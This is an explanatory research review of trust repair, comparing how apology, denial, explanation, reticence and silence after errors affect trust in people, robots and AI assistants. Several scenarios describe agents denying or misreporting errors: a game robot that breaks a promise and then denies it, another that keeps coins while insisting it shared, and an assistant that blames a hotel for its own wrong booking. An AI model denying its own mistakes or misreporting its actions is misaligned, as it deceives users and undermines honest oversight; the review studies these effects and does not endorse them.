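# Whether an AI agent's apology, denial or silence after its own error changes how much error people tolerate

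## Errors, reactions and tolerance: what is being measured

Trust repair is the study of what people, organisations and machines do to win back trust after letting someone down. It began in organisational psychology and now also covers robots, automated advisers and chatbots. In this report, an agent is any machine that acts or advises, such as a robot, a chatbot or a coding assistant, and an AI agent is one that runs on a modern AI model. All agents make mistakes, and their designers have to decide what, if anything, the agent should say afterwards. Whether that choice changes how much error people tolerate is still an open question.

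Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant to book a hotel room for 12 March, and the assistant books 13 March. The traveller points out the error. The assistant could apologise for booking the wrong night and accept that the fault was its own. It could explain, without expressing regret, that it read the date in the wrong time zone. It could deny the error and suggest that the hotel changed the booking. Or it could go on to the next item of the trip without mentioning the error.

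*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) gives the usual definitions of apology and denial. An apology accepts responsibility for a violation and expresses regret. A denial declares the allegation untrue, without accepting responsibility or expressing regret. *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022), which covers 22 studies of human–robot interaction (HRI), also counts a robot's rejecting the blame and placing it elsewhere as denial. An explanation gives the cause of the violation. Silence is the absence of any reaction, and most machine studies label it "no repair". It differs from reticence, a statement that neither confirms nor denies the violation ("I can't comment on that booking").

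Real reactions mix these elements, and seven of the 22 studies combined several of them. Correcting the booking is a separate act that can go with any reaction. If the apologising assistant is the only one that also moves the room to the 12th, the traveller's goodwill may have nothing to do with the apology.

### Trust and its violations

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) is the source of the idea of trust used in much of this research. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it. Taking the risk is a separate step, and people sometimes cooperate for reasons other than trust. A traveller may let an AI assistant book the next hotel only because their employer pays for no other tool.

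Kim and colleagues split trust in two. Trusting beliefs are what a person thinks the other party is like, and trusting intentions are the risks that person is prepared to run. Mayer and colleagues sort the beliefs under three heads:

- Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a person can trust an assistant to summarise email and not to handle dates.
- Benevolence is goodwill towards the person who trusts, beyond any motive of profit.
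- Integrity is adherence to principles which that person finds acceptable.

Benevolence and integrity need care when applied to a machine, because Mayer and colleagues meant their definition for parties that people see as acting with volition. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, point out that artificial agents have no intentions and that their choices reflect their developers' preferences. They still use the human terms to describe what people perceive. That seems fair, since the experimenters measure perceptions, but it leaves unclear whether a low integrity rating for the booking assistant concerns the software or the company behind it.

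A trust violation is an event that makes someone expect less of the party they relied on. It is a competence violation if people attribute it to a lack of skill or knowledge, and an integrity violation if they attribute it to dishonesty or disregard of accepted principles. The same act can therefore be either, depending on what people think caused it. The wrong hotel date is a competence violation if the traveller thinks the assistant muddled two time zones, but it becomes an integrity violation if the traveller learns that the assistant picked the 13th because the hotel pays a higher commission for that night.

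Experimenters can present the same act as a mistake or as deliberate. In the study by Kim and colleagues, participants watched a job interview with an accountant whose former colleagues said she had filed a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. Some heard that she had not known the tax rules well enough, and others that she had done it on purpose. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don’t Believe You*, used the same contrast in a tablet game. A robot promised not to immobilise its human opponent's spaceship but then immobilised it, exclaiming either that it had hit the wrong button or "Yes! You're immobilized!"

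People separate the two types less sharply than the study designs do. In a pilot study with 71 students, Kim and colleagues found that accusing the accountant of ignorance and accusing her of deliberate misfiling each lowered ratings of both her competence and her integrity.

An agent's own explanation can also frame its error. In the 2025 experiment by Kox and colleagues, a human or robotic partner led participants into a hazard during a simulated military mission. The partner then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. The experiment measured beliefs about the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity separately, which showed a difference that a single trust score would have hidden. The first explanation repaired all three beliefs, while the second repaired only the belief about ability.

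### Four outcomes that studies often merge

If the assistant apologises and the traveller seems satisfied, that could mean any of several things.

| Outcome | What it is | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | What people say they believe about the agent, or would risk on it | Agreement with statements on a rating scale |
| Reliance | What people do with the agent's output | How often they follow its advice, or how far they move towards it |
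| Forgiveness | Letting go of anger and of the wish to pay the agent back | Ratings of anger; whether people retaliate when they can |
| Continued use | Whether people come back to the agent | Choosing it again, or saying that they would |

Rating scales are the easiest of these instruments to use. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022) had people rate eight statements about a drone on a six-point scale, including that it provides good advice and that it cares about their wellbeing. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a shorter, three-item scale whose scores predict people's intention to rely on an AI application, which may differ from their actual reliance.

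Researchers measure reliance by giving people a task, often using the judge–advisor system, in which a person makes the decision and the agent only advises. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of this kind of decision-making in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, and 20 of them split the decision into steps. Typically the person answers alone, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. Where the answers are categories, researchers can measure how often people who first disagreed with the agent switch to its answer, which *Adjust for Trust* (2025) calls the switch rate. Where the answers are numbers, they can compute the weight of advice, which is how far the person moved towards the advice divided by the distance between the first guess and the advice. Someone who guesses that an airport transfer takes 40 minutes, gets 60 from the agent and settles on 50 has given the advice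 a weight of 0.5.

People's stated trust in a system often doesn't match how much they rely on it. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) thought poorly of AI's competence, especially in mathematics, but relied on it heavily, partly because they had nobody else to ask in the middle of the night. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), people's behavior in a game showed more trust in a robot with a modern synthetic voice than in one with the default voice, but their questionnaire answers showed the opposite.

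Forgiveness can also differ from stated trust. In the spaceship game, participants could immobilise the robot in return. Of those who had heard the robot exult and then deny everything, 60% immobilised it at the first opportunity, at least twice the share in any other group. Yet their trust ratings did not differ significantly from those of the other groups. Sebo and colleagues suspect that the choice reflected an immediate, visceral response and the questionnaire a more considered one. Timing alone may explain the difference, since the questionnaire came only after ten rounds, in which the robot had also passed up a later chance to immobilise the player.

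Even survey questions asked together can measure different things. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people about three kinds of chatbot mistake: factual errors (such as a wrong reservation time), invented citations and biased suggestions. For each kind, people rated whether they would be angry, whether they would stop using the chatbot, and whether they would trust its next answer. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a set of items varies together, was only 0.59 to 0.66 for the three ratings, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The team therefore removed the trust item from the scale. The remaining items, anger and the wish to quit, showed no significant difference between the kinds of mistake, but people were more willing to trust the next answer after a factual error than after either of the other two.

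Reviews tend to blur these distinctions. Of the 22 robot studies that Esterwood and Robert surveyed, 19 fall under the outcome "trust", which covers both ratings of the robot and behaviour such as compliance. A finding that an apology "repaired trust" may therefore mean that people thought better of the robot or that they did what it told them.

### Tolerance and the recovered share

Tolerance is how much error a person accepts before they rely less on an agent, override it or stop using it. Because tolerance is a threshold, a single rating after one mistake cannot measure it. For example, one traveller might start checking every booking after one wrong date, while another lets three pass first. If an apology leads the first traveller to let three pass too, it has raised their tolerance, but an observer would have to watch several bookings to see this.

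Measuring behaviour over several errors also helps researchers avoid reading too much into a first reaction. In the spaceship game, 45% of the players given the integrity framing immobilised the robot at the first opportunity, against 21% of those given the competence framing. At the next two opportunities, the groups no longer differed significantly. If the game had ended after one choice, researchers could have mistaken brief annoyance for a lasting loss of tolerance. More recent experiments run longer. *Red or blue door*, for example, tracks trust and compliance through repeated violations and repairs. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), a robot errs repeatedly, and participants answer separate questions about their trust in it and their willingness to work with it again.

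Behaviour can be a misleading measure of tolerance. People can look tolerant because they never noticed an error or because they had no alternative. A good test makes the errors visible and gives people another way to do the task. More tolerance is not always better, since trust should match how reliable the agent is.

For stated trust there is a simple way to express how much a reaction repairs, provided that researchers measure trust three times:

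**Recovered share = (trust after the reaction − trust after the violation) ÷ (trust before the violation − trust after the violation)**

Suppose the traveller's trust in the assistant is 6 on a seven-point scale, falls to 3 after the wrong booking and rises to 4.5 after the apology. The recovered share is (4.5 − 3) ÷ (6 − 3) = 0.5, so the apology restored half of the lost trust. A share of 1 means full repair, 0 means none, and a negative share means that trust fell further after the reaction. The share becomes unstable when the error hardly lowered trust, because the divisor is then close to zero. It also doesn't measure tolerance, because it describes recovery from one error and not the effect of a second.

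### Why a study needs a silent agent

Trust may return without any response from the agent, so a recovered share of 0.5 after an apology does not show that the apology had any effect. Measuring how much trust returns by itself requires a group that gets silence.

In a 2022 study by Kox and colleagues, participants watched videos of a house search in which a drone scouted ahead. On the second floor, the drone reported that the way was clear, but the participant then ran into a thief or a smoking bomb. Half of the 64 civilians then heard a message in which the drone attributed the error to a faulty camera signal or faulty object detection and apologized for putting them in danger. The other half heard nothing. Across both groups, mean trust on a six-point scale fell from 4.45 to 2.73, then rose to 3.29.

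Trust rose by 0.80 points after the apology and by 0.34 points after silence, and both gains were statistically significant. The average loss had been about 1.7 points, so trust recovered roughly 46% of the loss after the apology and 20% after silence. Without the silent group, the full 46% would have been attributed to the apology. Kox and colleagues suggest that every moment without a new hazard may have reassured people. In a second sample, of 65 military participants, trust also recovered, and the apology made no significant difference.

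Measuring trust before the reaction also matters. At the end of the civilian study, trust in the apologising drone was 0.74 points higher than trust in the silent one. But the two groups already differed by 0.29 points before anyone had heard an apology, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Comparing only the final scores would have made the apology look considerably more effective than it was.

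Many experiments lack one or both of these safeguards. The main studies by Kim and colleagues compare apology with denial, so they can show which works better in a given case but not whether either works better than saying nothing. Kim and colleagues measured trust both before and after the accusation only in the pilot, with different students, because answering the same questions three times might have revealed to participants what the researchers expected. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis that included only robot studies with a no-repair condition. Across 22 studies and 3,763 participants, repair had a real but very small advantage over no repair.

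Studies of which apology people prefer are even further from measuring tolerance. Ashktorab and colleagues showed participants two apologies at a time and had them pick one. There were three types: a bare "I'm sorry", one that explained the error and one that dwelt on the harm. Every option contained an apology and the same correction, and every conversation ended with the fictional user thanking the chatbot. People generally preferred the explanation, but someone can prefer that apology for a wrong reservation time and still book the next table by phone. The ranking could be the same whether all three apologies raised tolerance, lowered it or had no effect.

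## How apology, denial and silence work between people

Early experiments on responses to accusations gave contradictory results. In some that Kim and colleagues reviewed, victims thought better of a wrongdoer who apologised, and they retaliated less harshly. In others, denial worked better. People who watched a staged political debate were readier to vote for a candidate who denied sexual or financial misconduct than for one who apologised, and readers judged a fictitious senator less severely for denying a bribe than for admitting it. To reconcile these results, Kim and colleagues proposed that apology works better after a competence violation and denial works better after an integrity violation.

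### Guilt and intended redemption

Kim and colleagues start from two things people want to know about anyone accused of a trust violation, which are whether the person did it (guilt) and whether the person means to do better (intended redemption). An apology confirms guilt, which lowers trust, but also signals an intention to avoid the same failure in future, which raises trust. A denial casts doubt on guilt but gives no reason to expect change, since people who did nothing wrong have nothing to put right. The better response therefore depends on how heavily people weigh guilt against redemption.

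People weigh evidence about skill and honesty differently because they make different assumptions about the two, according to a model that the psychologists Reeder and Brewer published in 1979. People assume that a skilled person sometimes performs badly, through lack of effort or bad luck, but that an unskilled person can't perform well. They therefore treat one success as good evidence of skill and one failure as only weak evidence against it. They also assume that an honest person never cheats, but that dishonest people behave honestly whenever they have nothing to gain by cheating or somebody is watching. They therefore treat one dishonest act as strong evidence of bad character and one honest act as very weak evidence of good character.

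A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The figures in this table are invented and describe an accountant who handles difficult tax returns and has opportunities to cheat.

| Evidence | Probability if she has the quality | Probability if she lacks it | Likelihood ratio |
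|---|---|---|---|
| She gets a difficult return right | 60% (skilled) | 5% (unskilled) | 12 to 1 in favour of skill |
| She gets a difficult return wrong | 40% (skilled) | 95% (unskilled) | About 2.4 to 1 against skill |
| She files honestly when she could cheat | 99% (honest) | 70% (dishonest) | About 1.4 to 1 in favour of honesty |
| She files a false return on purpose | 1% (honest) | 30% (dishonest) | 30 to 1 against honesty |

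Suppose an employer begins 80% sure that the accountant is skilled and 80% sure that she is honest (odds of 4 to 1). One wrong return divides the odds on skill by 2.4, leaving the employer about 63% sure. If she then gets a difficult return right, that rises to 95%, higher than at the start. But one deliberately false return divides the odds on honesty by 30, leaving the employer only 12% sure. An honest return after that raises the figure to 16%, and she would need ten of them to get back to 80%.

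The same invented figures show how much an admission lowers confidence when nobody is sure what happened. Suppose a denial leaves the employer thinking there is a 40% chance that she did it, while an apology makes it certain. Suppose also that if she didn't do it, the employer's confidence returns to 80%. Averaged over the two possibilities, confidence in her skill is 73% after a denial and 63% after an apology, a difference of 10 points. Confidence in her honesty is 53% after a denial and 12% after an apology, a difference of 41 points. A sincere intention to improve might well make up for the 10 points, particularly as later successes count for so much in judgements of skill, but it is hard to see how it could make up for the 41-point loss of confidence in her honesty.

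### The accountant's interview

Kim and colleagues tested the prediction with the accountant's job interview. In their first study, 200 business students played a manager deciding whether to hire her for a year as a senior tax accountant. Half heard the accusation of ignorance and half heard the accusation of deliberate misfiling. She either took the whole blame, apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied responsibility, put the accusation down to office politics at her old firm and said the new firm would have nothing to worry about. The students then rated her competence and integrity, how much they would risk on her, how likely they were to hire her and how much responsibility they would give her.

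Whether an apology or a denial worked better depended on the accusation. When the accusation was ignorance, students rated her integrity at 5.32 on a seven-point scale after an apology and 4.27 after a denial. When it was deliberate misfiling, the ratings were 2.73 after an apology and 4.39 after a denial. This interaction between accusation and reaction was also significant, though weaker, for hiring and job responsibilities, but not for perceived competence or general willingness to take risks on her.

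The evidence favored denial more consistently than apology. After the accusation of deliberate misfiling, denial scored higher than apology on perceived integrity, hiring (4.45 against 3.57) and responsibilities (3.55 against 3.08). After the accusation of ignorance, apology scored clearly higher only on perceived integrity. Its lead on hiring was small (4.56 against 4.22), and students gave the candidate the same level of responsibility (3.04) after either response.

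Beliefs about her honesty also seem to have driven decisions about hiring and responsibilities. When Kim and colleagues controlled for perceived integrity and competence, the interaction disappeared for both decisions, while perceived integrity still strongly predicted them. The design is weakened because neither answer was a pure apology or a pure denial. The denial came with a rival explanation and a reassurance, either of which may account for some of its success.

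### When the truth comes out

The students in the first study had only hearsay about the accountant's guilt. In the second, 444 students watched the same interviews and then read a memo with a ruling by the state accountancy board, which either cleared her or found her guilty. The type of accusation still mattered for four of the five measures, all except perceived competence, even though everyone now knew whether she was guilty. It should have stopped mattering if apology and denial affected trust only by changing people's estimates of guilt, so Kim and colleagues conclude that these reactions also convey something about redemption.

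Their averages combine the guilty accountant with the innocent one, however, and denial's advantage after an accusation of deliberate misfiling came almost entirely from the students who learned that she was innocent. Those students rated her integrity at 5.30 if she had denied the charge and 3.39 if she had apologised for something she hadn't done. When the board found her guilty, the results were different:

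| The board found her guilty of | Her earlier answer | Perceived integrity | Willingness to risk | Hiring | Responsibilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An error from ignorance | Apology | 4.60 | 3.19 | 4.21 | 2.97 |
| An error from ignorance | Denial | 2.62 | 2.63 | 2.85 | 2.82 |
| Deliberate misfiling | Apology | 2.63 | 2.90 | 4.07 | 3.15 |
| Deliberate misfiling | Denial | 2.72 | 3.05 | 2.82 | 2.98 |

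In the lower half of the table, an accountant who had falsified a return and then lied about it was rated no lower for integrity than one who admitted the same fraud. Kim and colleagues found "virtually no detriment" from the lie on most measures and worried that people reward false denials by punishing them so little. A likely reason is that the fraud had already pushed her integrity rating close to the bottom, so people learned little about her from the lie that they didn't already believe.

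But lying did lower her perceived competence, from 5.78 to 5.11, and her hiring score, from 4.07 to 2.82. The large drop in the hiring score matters because hiring is the closest thing in the study to a decision about whether to go on dealing with someone. A manager could apparently think both women equally dishonest and still prefer to hire the one who had confessed.

Lying about an honest mistake did much more damage. It cut the accountant's perceived integrity from 4.60 to 2.62, about the same score as for deliberate fraud. The ruling's wording may have contributed, since it used "malfeasance", a strong word for not knowing the tax code. It can't be the whole explanation, because the students who saw her apologise also read a ruling and still rated her integrity at 4.60.

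### Declining to comment

People facing an accusation often neither admit nor deny it. They may want to protect a colleague, keep a confidence or follow a lawyer's advice. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) extended the experiments to this third reaction, reticence.

Ferrin and colleagues predicted that reticence would work less well than it should if people only weighed guilt against redemption. If they did, reticence would fall between an apology and a denial. After an accusation of dishonesty, for example, it would do better than an apology, which admits guilt, and worse than a denial, which disputes it. The prediction drew on an idea from the philosopher Spinoza, which the psychologist Daniel Gilbert later tested in experiments. On this view, people believe a claim as soon as they understand it, and reject it afterwards only if they have the attention and the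 motive to do so.

Someone who hears an accusation begins by believing it. A denial gives them a reason to stop believing that the accused is guilty, and an apology for incompetence gives them a reason to stop believing that the accused will fail again. Reticence gives them neither reason, so it should work no better than the weaker of the other two responses, which is apology after an integrity violation and denial after a competence violation.

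The first test used the accountant's interview again, with 102 graduate students. In the reticent version she would not say whether the accusation was true, because she thought the details should stay between her and her former firm. The second test, with 241 undergraduates in Singapore, was about a chief executive who had asked staff to accept a 10% pay cut and promised to give up a payout of preferred stock worth about 10% of his own pay. A newspaper article then quoted anonymous insiders who alleged that he had received the stock because his contract did not allow the payout to be cancelled. The versions differed in whether he had known this when he made the promise, and in whether he apologised, denied receiving the stock or declined to comment for legal reasons.

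Ferrin and colleagues pooled the two types of accusation and compared reticence with the stronger and the weaker reaction in each case. In Singapore, reticence did about as badly as the weaker reaction, as predicted. Perceived integrity averaged 3.77 after the stronger reaction, 3.13 after the weaker one and 3.04 after reticence, and willingness to take risks followed the same pattern. Among the American students, reticence did about as badly as the weaker reaction on hiring but significantly better on perceived integrity (3.88 against 3.18), which is closer to the middle position that the simpler theory predicts.

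Pooling the two accusations also hides differences between them. After the allegation that the chief executive had knowingly deceived his staff, people were as willing to take risks on him when he declined to comment (2.82) as when he denied it (2.83), and less willing when he apologised (2.39). After the allegation of ignorance, declining to comment produced the lowest averages, with perceived integrity at 3.60 against 3.99 for denial and 4.70 for apology. The claim that reticence always matches the weaker reaction therefore oversimplifies, because reticence did about as well as the stronger reaction after the allegation of deception and worse than the weaker one after the allegation of ignorance. In both studies, though, reticence never produced a higher average than the stronger reaction on integrity, risk or hiring.

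People judged the chief executive more harshly for refusing to comment, even though they didn't consider the refusal improper. The Singapore students gave it a median rating of 4.33 on a seven-point scale of legitimacy and appropriateness, slightly above the midpoint. If innocent people usually deny accusations and guilty people often avoid the question, a refusal to comment is some evidence of guilt, though it may be weak evidence where lawyers forbid everybody to comment. Ferrin and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they call this harsher judgment irrational and unfair on the grounds that a refusal to comment logically carries no information about guilt.

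Ferrin and colleagues tested reticence, not silence, despite their paper's title. The accountant and the chief executive both acknowledged the accusation and explained why they would not answer it, and the accountant added that her new employer would have no cause for concern. Someone who says nothing gives no reason or reassurance, and may not even have noticed the accusation. Silence could therefore do worse than reticence if it looks evasive or careless, or better if the matter seems too trivial to need an answer, but these experiments don't show which is more likely.

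### How much trust came back

Ferrin and colleagues ran a pilot in which 36 undergraduates rated the accountant immediately before and after the accusation. Among those who heard that she had misfiled deliberately, perceived integrity fell from 4.93 to 2.93, a loss of 2.00 points. In the main study, it was 4.41 after a denial, 3.57 after reticence and 2.22 after an apology. The recovered share for denial is therefore (4.41 − 2.93) ÷ 2.00 = 0.74. The table gives the same calculation for the other reactions and for the accusation of ignorance.

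| Reaction | Accused of deliberate misfiling: integrity | Accused of ignorance: integrity | Accused of ignorance: competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | −0.36 | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| Denial | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Reticence | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

Sharma, Schoorman and Ballinger (2022) reviewed four decades of research in *How Can It Be Made Right Again?* and count any rise in trust above its level after the transgression as repair. By that standard, denying the deliberate misfiling restored about three quarters of the lost belief in the accountant's integrity, while apologising for it restored none and seems to have made matters worse.

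These shares are rough because the "before" and "after accusation" ratings came from undergraduates in the pilot, while the people who saw the reactions were graduate students in the main study, with an average of six years' work experience. The groups were also small. Only 15 pilot participants heard the accusation of deliberate misfiling, and 17 people in the main study saw each reaction to it.

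In the pilot for an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, the same accusation lowered perceived integrity from 5.11 to 2.14. In their main study, denial restored a 0.76 share of that loss and apology restored 0.20. The figure for denial is almost identical to the one from Ferrin and colleagues, but the figure for apology is positive, whereas Ferrin's was negative. It is therefore safer to say that an apology for dishonesty restored little or nothing than that it did further damage.

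The low ratings after the accusation may be partly due to how they were collected. The pilot students gave their ratings when the video stopped, just after the accusation and before the accountant could respond. Kim and colleagues suspect that the interruption left viewers wondering what else might emerge, which would explain why an accusation of ignorance also lowered ratings of her honesty. Some of the apparent recovery may come simply from letting the interview continue.

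### What an apology for incompetence repairs

After the accusation of ignorance, an apology raised perceived integrity to slightly above its original level and restored about two thirds of the lost perceived competence. But competence recovered nearly as much after a denial or a refusal to comment, so little of that recovery is due to the apology. Compared with a denial, the apology added 0.77 points to perceived integrity but only 0.11 to perceived competence.

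In the other experiments, apologising also raised perceived integrity more than perceived competence. In the first study by Kim and colleagues, apologising for ignorance added 1.05 points to perceived integrity and 0.10 to perceived competence. In the Singapore experiment, it added 0.71 points to perceived integrity and nothing to perceived competence.

This fits poorly with the theory that Kim and colleagues set out to test. If an apology for incompetence works by persuading people that the person will perform better next time, it should improve their view of the person's competence. Instead, it improved their view of the person's honesty. The competence questions could have missed the effect of a credible plan to study the tax code, because they covered only what the accountant already knew. Such a plan might still have affected hiring, but the benefits of apologising there were small.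 The simpler reading is that people were rewarding candour.

An accountant who admits she doesn't know the tax code is easier to work with than one who hides it, because the employer knows to check the returns. But she will keep getting them wrong until she learns the rules. Even if an apology makes people trust her honesty more, it gives them no reason to accept more errors from her.

### How well the pattern holds up

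The experiments described so far come from a single team, and most use the same video scenario. Other teams' results are mixed on whether denial works better than apology after an integrity violation.

The best independent support comes from *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis, 2017). In the study, 282 students at Lund University in Sweden read an article about Renergi, an invented energy company whose executives had allegedly bribed foreign officials to win contracts. In the weak-evidence version, investigations were still under way and the alleged recipients denied taking money. In the strong-evidence version, hidden-camera footage showed a Renergi executive bribing an Indian official. A second article then reported either that the company had admitted the bribery and apologised, or that it had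 strongly denied the allegations as groundless.

When the evidence was weak, denial did better than apology on every measure. Perceived integrity, for instance, was 3.59 after a denial and 2.44 after an apology. Fuoli and colleagues expected the footage to reverse this, but denial still led on perceived integrity, 3.16 to 2.43. With the footage, the two responses were about equal on perceived ability and on people's willingness to rely on the company.

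Readers who saw the footage rated the "strong" evidence at only 4.84 out of 7 on average, so many of them still had doubts. Fuoli and colleagues also point out that Swedes tend to trust their courts and seldom encounter corruption, which may have made a Swedish firm's denial easier to believe. The study therefore extends the evidence for denial's advantage to cases where guilt looks probable, but not to cases where it is certain.

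Fuoli and colleagues also had to explain why research on crisis communication, which studies how companies respond to disasters and scandals, mostly favours apology. Their main explanation is that those experiments tend to concern accidents, such as plane crashes and faulty products, which are closer to competence violations and leave physical evidence that makes denial difficult. The apologies in those studies were also often combined with other measures. In one study, the company offered to pay the victims' medical bills.

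*Denial and Empathy* (2019), an experiment with 240 American students, found no overall difference in trust between apology and denial after an integrity violation. A dishonest boss had deprived either the participant of a promotion or the whole firm of its annual bonus, and then apologised or denied it when the participant complained. Denial did better than apology only on willingness to take risks, and only when the harm was personal. The boss's tone mattered more. Participants rated the boss's integrity clearly higher when a denial showed understanding of their anger than when it was cold. Showing the same understanding in an apology made no difference to trust.

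That result is not a clear failure to replicate, because the apology may have been too weak. Participants who read it gave the boss an average of only 2.59 on a five-point scale for taking responsibility. Trust was also so low in every group that there was little room for it to be lower after one reaction than another.

*Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, an experiment with 368 people, suggests why results might vary. An organisation's apology raised trust relative to an excuse or a refusal because people found it more credible, but it also lowered trust through a separate effect. If the two effects are similar in size, modest changes in wording or setting could determine whether an apology gains or loses trust overall. Some later studies look like replications but don't address the question. Gao and Yan (2022), in *Verbal or Written?*, gave the accountant scenario to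 499 students in China, but their accountant always apologised, either in speech or in a letter.

Apology looks better in the evidence on forgiveness. *Revisiting the Power of Apology* (2025), a meta-analysis of 87 journal articles, found that apologies promote forgiveness and reduce aggression and the desire for revenge. This need not conflict with the accountant experiments, since a manager might stop being angry with someone who confesses to fraud but still not let her handle a client's tax return. Apologies don't always calm people, though. In *Denial and Empathy*, people who received an apology described their feelings slightly more negatively than people who received a denial, perhaps because the apology removed any doubt that the boss had wronged them.

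Several features of the accountant experiments limit how far anyone should generalise from them:

- The accused was a stranger. Kim and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to longer relationships, but they also cite research on cooperation in which admitting a breach worked better than denying it after short interactions and worse after long ones.
- The participants were students, and mostly onlookers. They played managers who were considering a candidate, and her false tax return had cost them nothing.
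- They gave their ratings within minutes. A denial that works on the day may look very different after a month of further evidence, and Fuoli and colleagues stress that their own results cover only the short term.
- Repair was usually partial. After either reaction, trust in the accountant was well above the low point in the pilot but generally still below where it had started.

### Errors in plain view

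These findings are hard to apply to agents, mainly because denial did well where people could not be sure what had happened, and many of an agent's errors are easy to see. For example, a traveller who asked for 12 March can see that the confirmation is for 13 March, even if the assistant denies the error.

Among the human results, the closest match to an AI agent's error is the accountant whom the board found guilty of a mistake made out of ignorance. Denying the mistake lowered her perceived integrity by almost two points and her hiring score by 1.36, while apologising gave her the best scores of any guilty accountant on integrity, risk and hiring. This suggests that if an agent denies an obvious mistake, people will see it as a failure of integrity rather than competence.

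An error can be only partly visible, however. The traveller can see that the date is wrong, but probably can't see whether the assistant or the hotel's booking system caused it. The assistant could therefore admit the error but deny responsibility for it, much as the accountant blamed office politics.

Other errors stay hidden, such as a wrong exchange rate used in the total for a long trip. The human experiments are no guide to these errors, because the accountant, the chief executive and the energy company were all answering an accusation. An agent may be the only party able to reveal the error.

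## What happens when a machine apologises, denies or says nothing

Robots that respond to their mistakes regain only slightly more trust than robots that say nothing, according to the meta-analysis of 22 studies that Hindi reported. The difference was statistically significant, but Connor Esterwood, who did the analysis with Lionel Robert, called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful". Among the responses, apologies and explanations worked best.

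Researchers often express the size of an effect in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's ratings spread around the average. By convention, a small effect is 0.2 standard deviations. On a seven-point scale where ratings have a standard deviation of 1.3, which is typical of the experiments below, a repair with an effect of that size would raise average trust by about a quarter of a point. If we randomly paired users who had heard the repair with users who had heard nothing, the one who had heard it would trust the robot more in about 56 pairs out of 100, compared with 50 if the repair had no effect.

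A rise in trust of 0.2 standard deviations is next to nothing for a single user, but it might matter to a company with millions of users. Suppose half of them would abandon an agent that said nothing after a mistake, because their trust had fallen below some personal limit. The rise would cut that share to about 42%, so the company would keep eight more users in every hundred. This assumes that people act on the trust they report, which they often don't.

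An effect this small would also explain much of the disagreement between studies. With 50 people in each group, researchers would have only about a one-in-six chance of finding a significant difference. To raise that to 80%, they would need about 390 people in each group, and few robot experiments come close. Mixed results are therefore unsurprising, and Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust and three in which it didn't.

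The tally for explanations looks even worse. Nagy (2023), in *Trust in human-robot collaboration*, listed three studies in which explanations repaired trust and eight in which they did not, with one study counted in both groups. Yet explanations were one of the two best responses in the meta-analysis. Counting significant results can make a weak effect look like no effect, which is the main reason to pool the data instead.

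Pooling also has a drawback, because the average combines reactions that help with others that may do harm. For example, *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites evidence that denial sometimes does worse than no attempt at repair. A designer who wants to know what an agent should say after a particular kind of error needs experiments that compare the reactions directly.

### Five reactions in one game

The experiment behind *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* compared apology, denial, explanation, compensation and silence after both competence and integrity violations. The figures below come from Nagy's thesis, which gives the full results for the 217 participants who remained after exclusions.

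Participants played an online game with Pepper, a humanoid robot that appeared only as a picture. In each of seven rounds, the human and the robot had 30 seconds to search separate parts of a maze for gold coins. Each then decided, without knowing the other's choice, whether to put their coins into a team score or keep them. If both shared, the game multiplied the two amounts, so the team scored nothing for the round if either player had found no coins. If only one shared, that player got nothing. A high team score earned a bonus of $1.40 and a high individual score earned $0.40, so sharing was the better choice for anyone who expected the robot to find coins and share them.

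For three rounds the robot found coins and shared them. Then it let its partner down four times in a row. In the competence version, it chose to share but had found no coins. In the integrity version, it found between three and five coins each time and kept them all. The team earned nothing from those four rounds in either version.

After each failure the robot sent a message, except in the silent groups. In the apologies, it accepted the blame ("My apologies for being a bad teammate"). In the denials, it blamed the game or insisted that it had contributed. Its explanations for keeping the coins were frank, and in one it said that it had found a lot of coins and wanted them for itself. In the compensation messages, it offered to make up for the loss, for instance by finding extra coins in the next round.

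The table shows average end-of-game ratings on a seven-point scale. "Moral trust" combines ratings of how ethical, transparent and benevolent the robot seemed.

| Reaction | Competence violation: moral trust | Competence violation: willing to collaborate again | Integrity violation: moral trust | Integrity violation: willing to collaborate again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 3.76 | 3.43 | 1.90 | 1.77 |
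| Denial | 3.75 | 3.71 | 2.45 | 3.07 |
| Explanation | 3.83 | 2.92 | 2.80 | 2.64 |
| Compensation | 4.68 | 5.05 | 2.46 | 2.84 |
| Silence | 3.86 | 4.00 | 3.09 | 2.62 |

Compensation did best overall. Across both kinds of violation, people were more willing to collaborate again with a robot that offered compensation than with one that apologised (3.95 against 2.60), and they trusted its performance more (4.15 against 3.34). Both differences were significant. But the difference between compensation and silence was not significant on either measure, so Nagy's conclusion that compensation beat every other reaction is too strong.

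In the last three rounds, people rated the apologising robot significantly less honest than the silent one (2.77 against 3.99). The most likely reason is that the robot kept apologising for something and then doing it again. Nagy suggests that participants may have heard the messages as "empty words". But the compensation offers should have seemed just as empty, because the robot never delivered any extra coins. Perhaps an offer gives people something to look forward to, while an apology only confirms what they have lost. The experiment can't show whether this is right, and we can learn little from it about real compensation because nobody received any.

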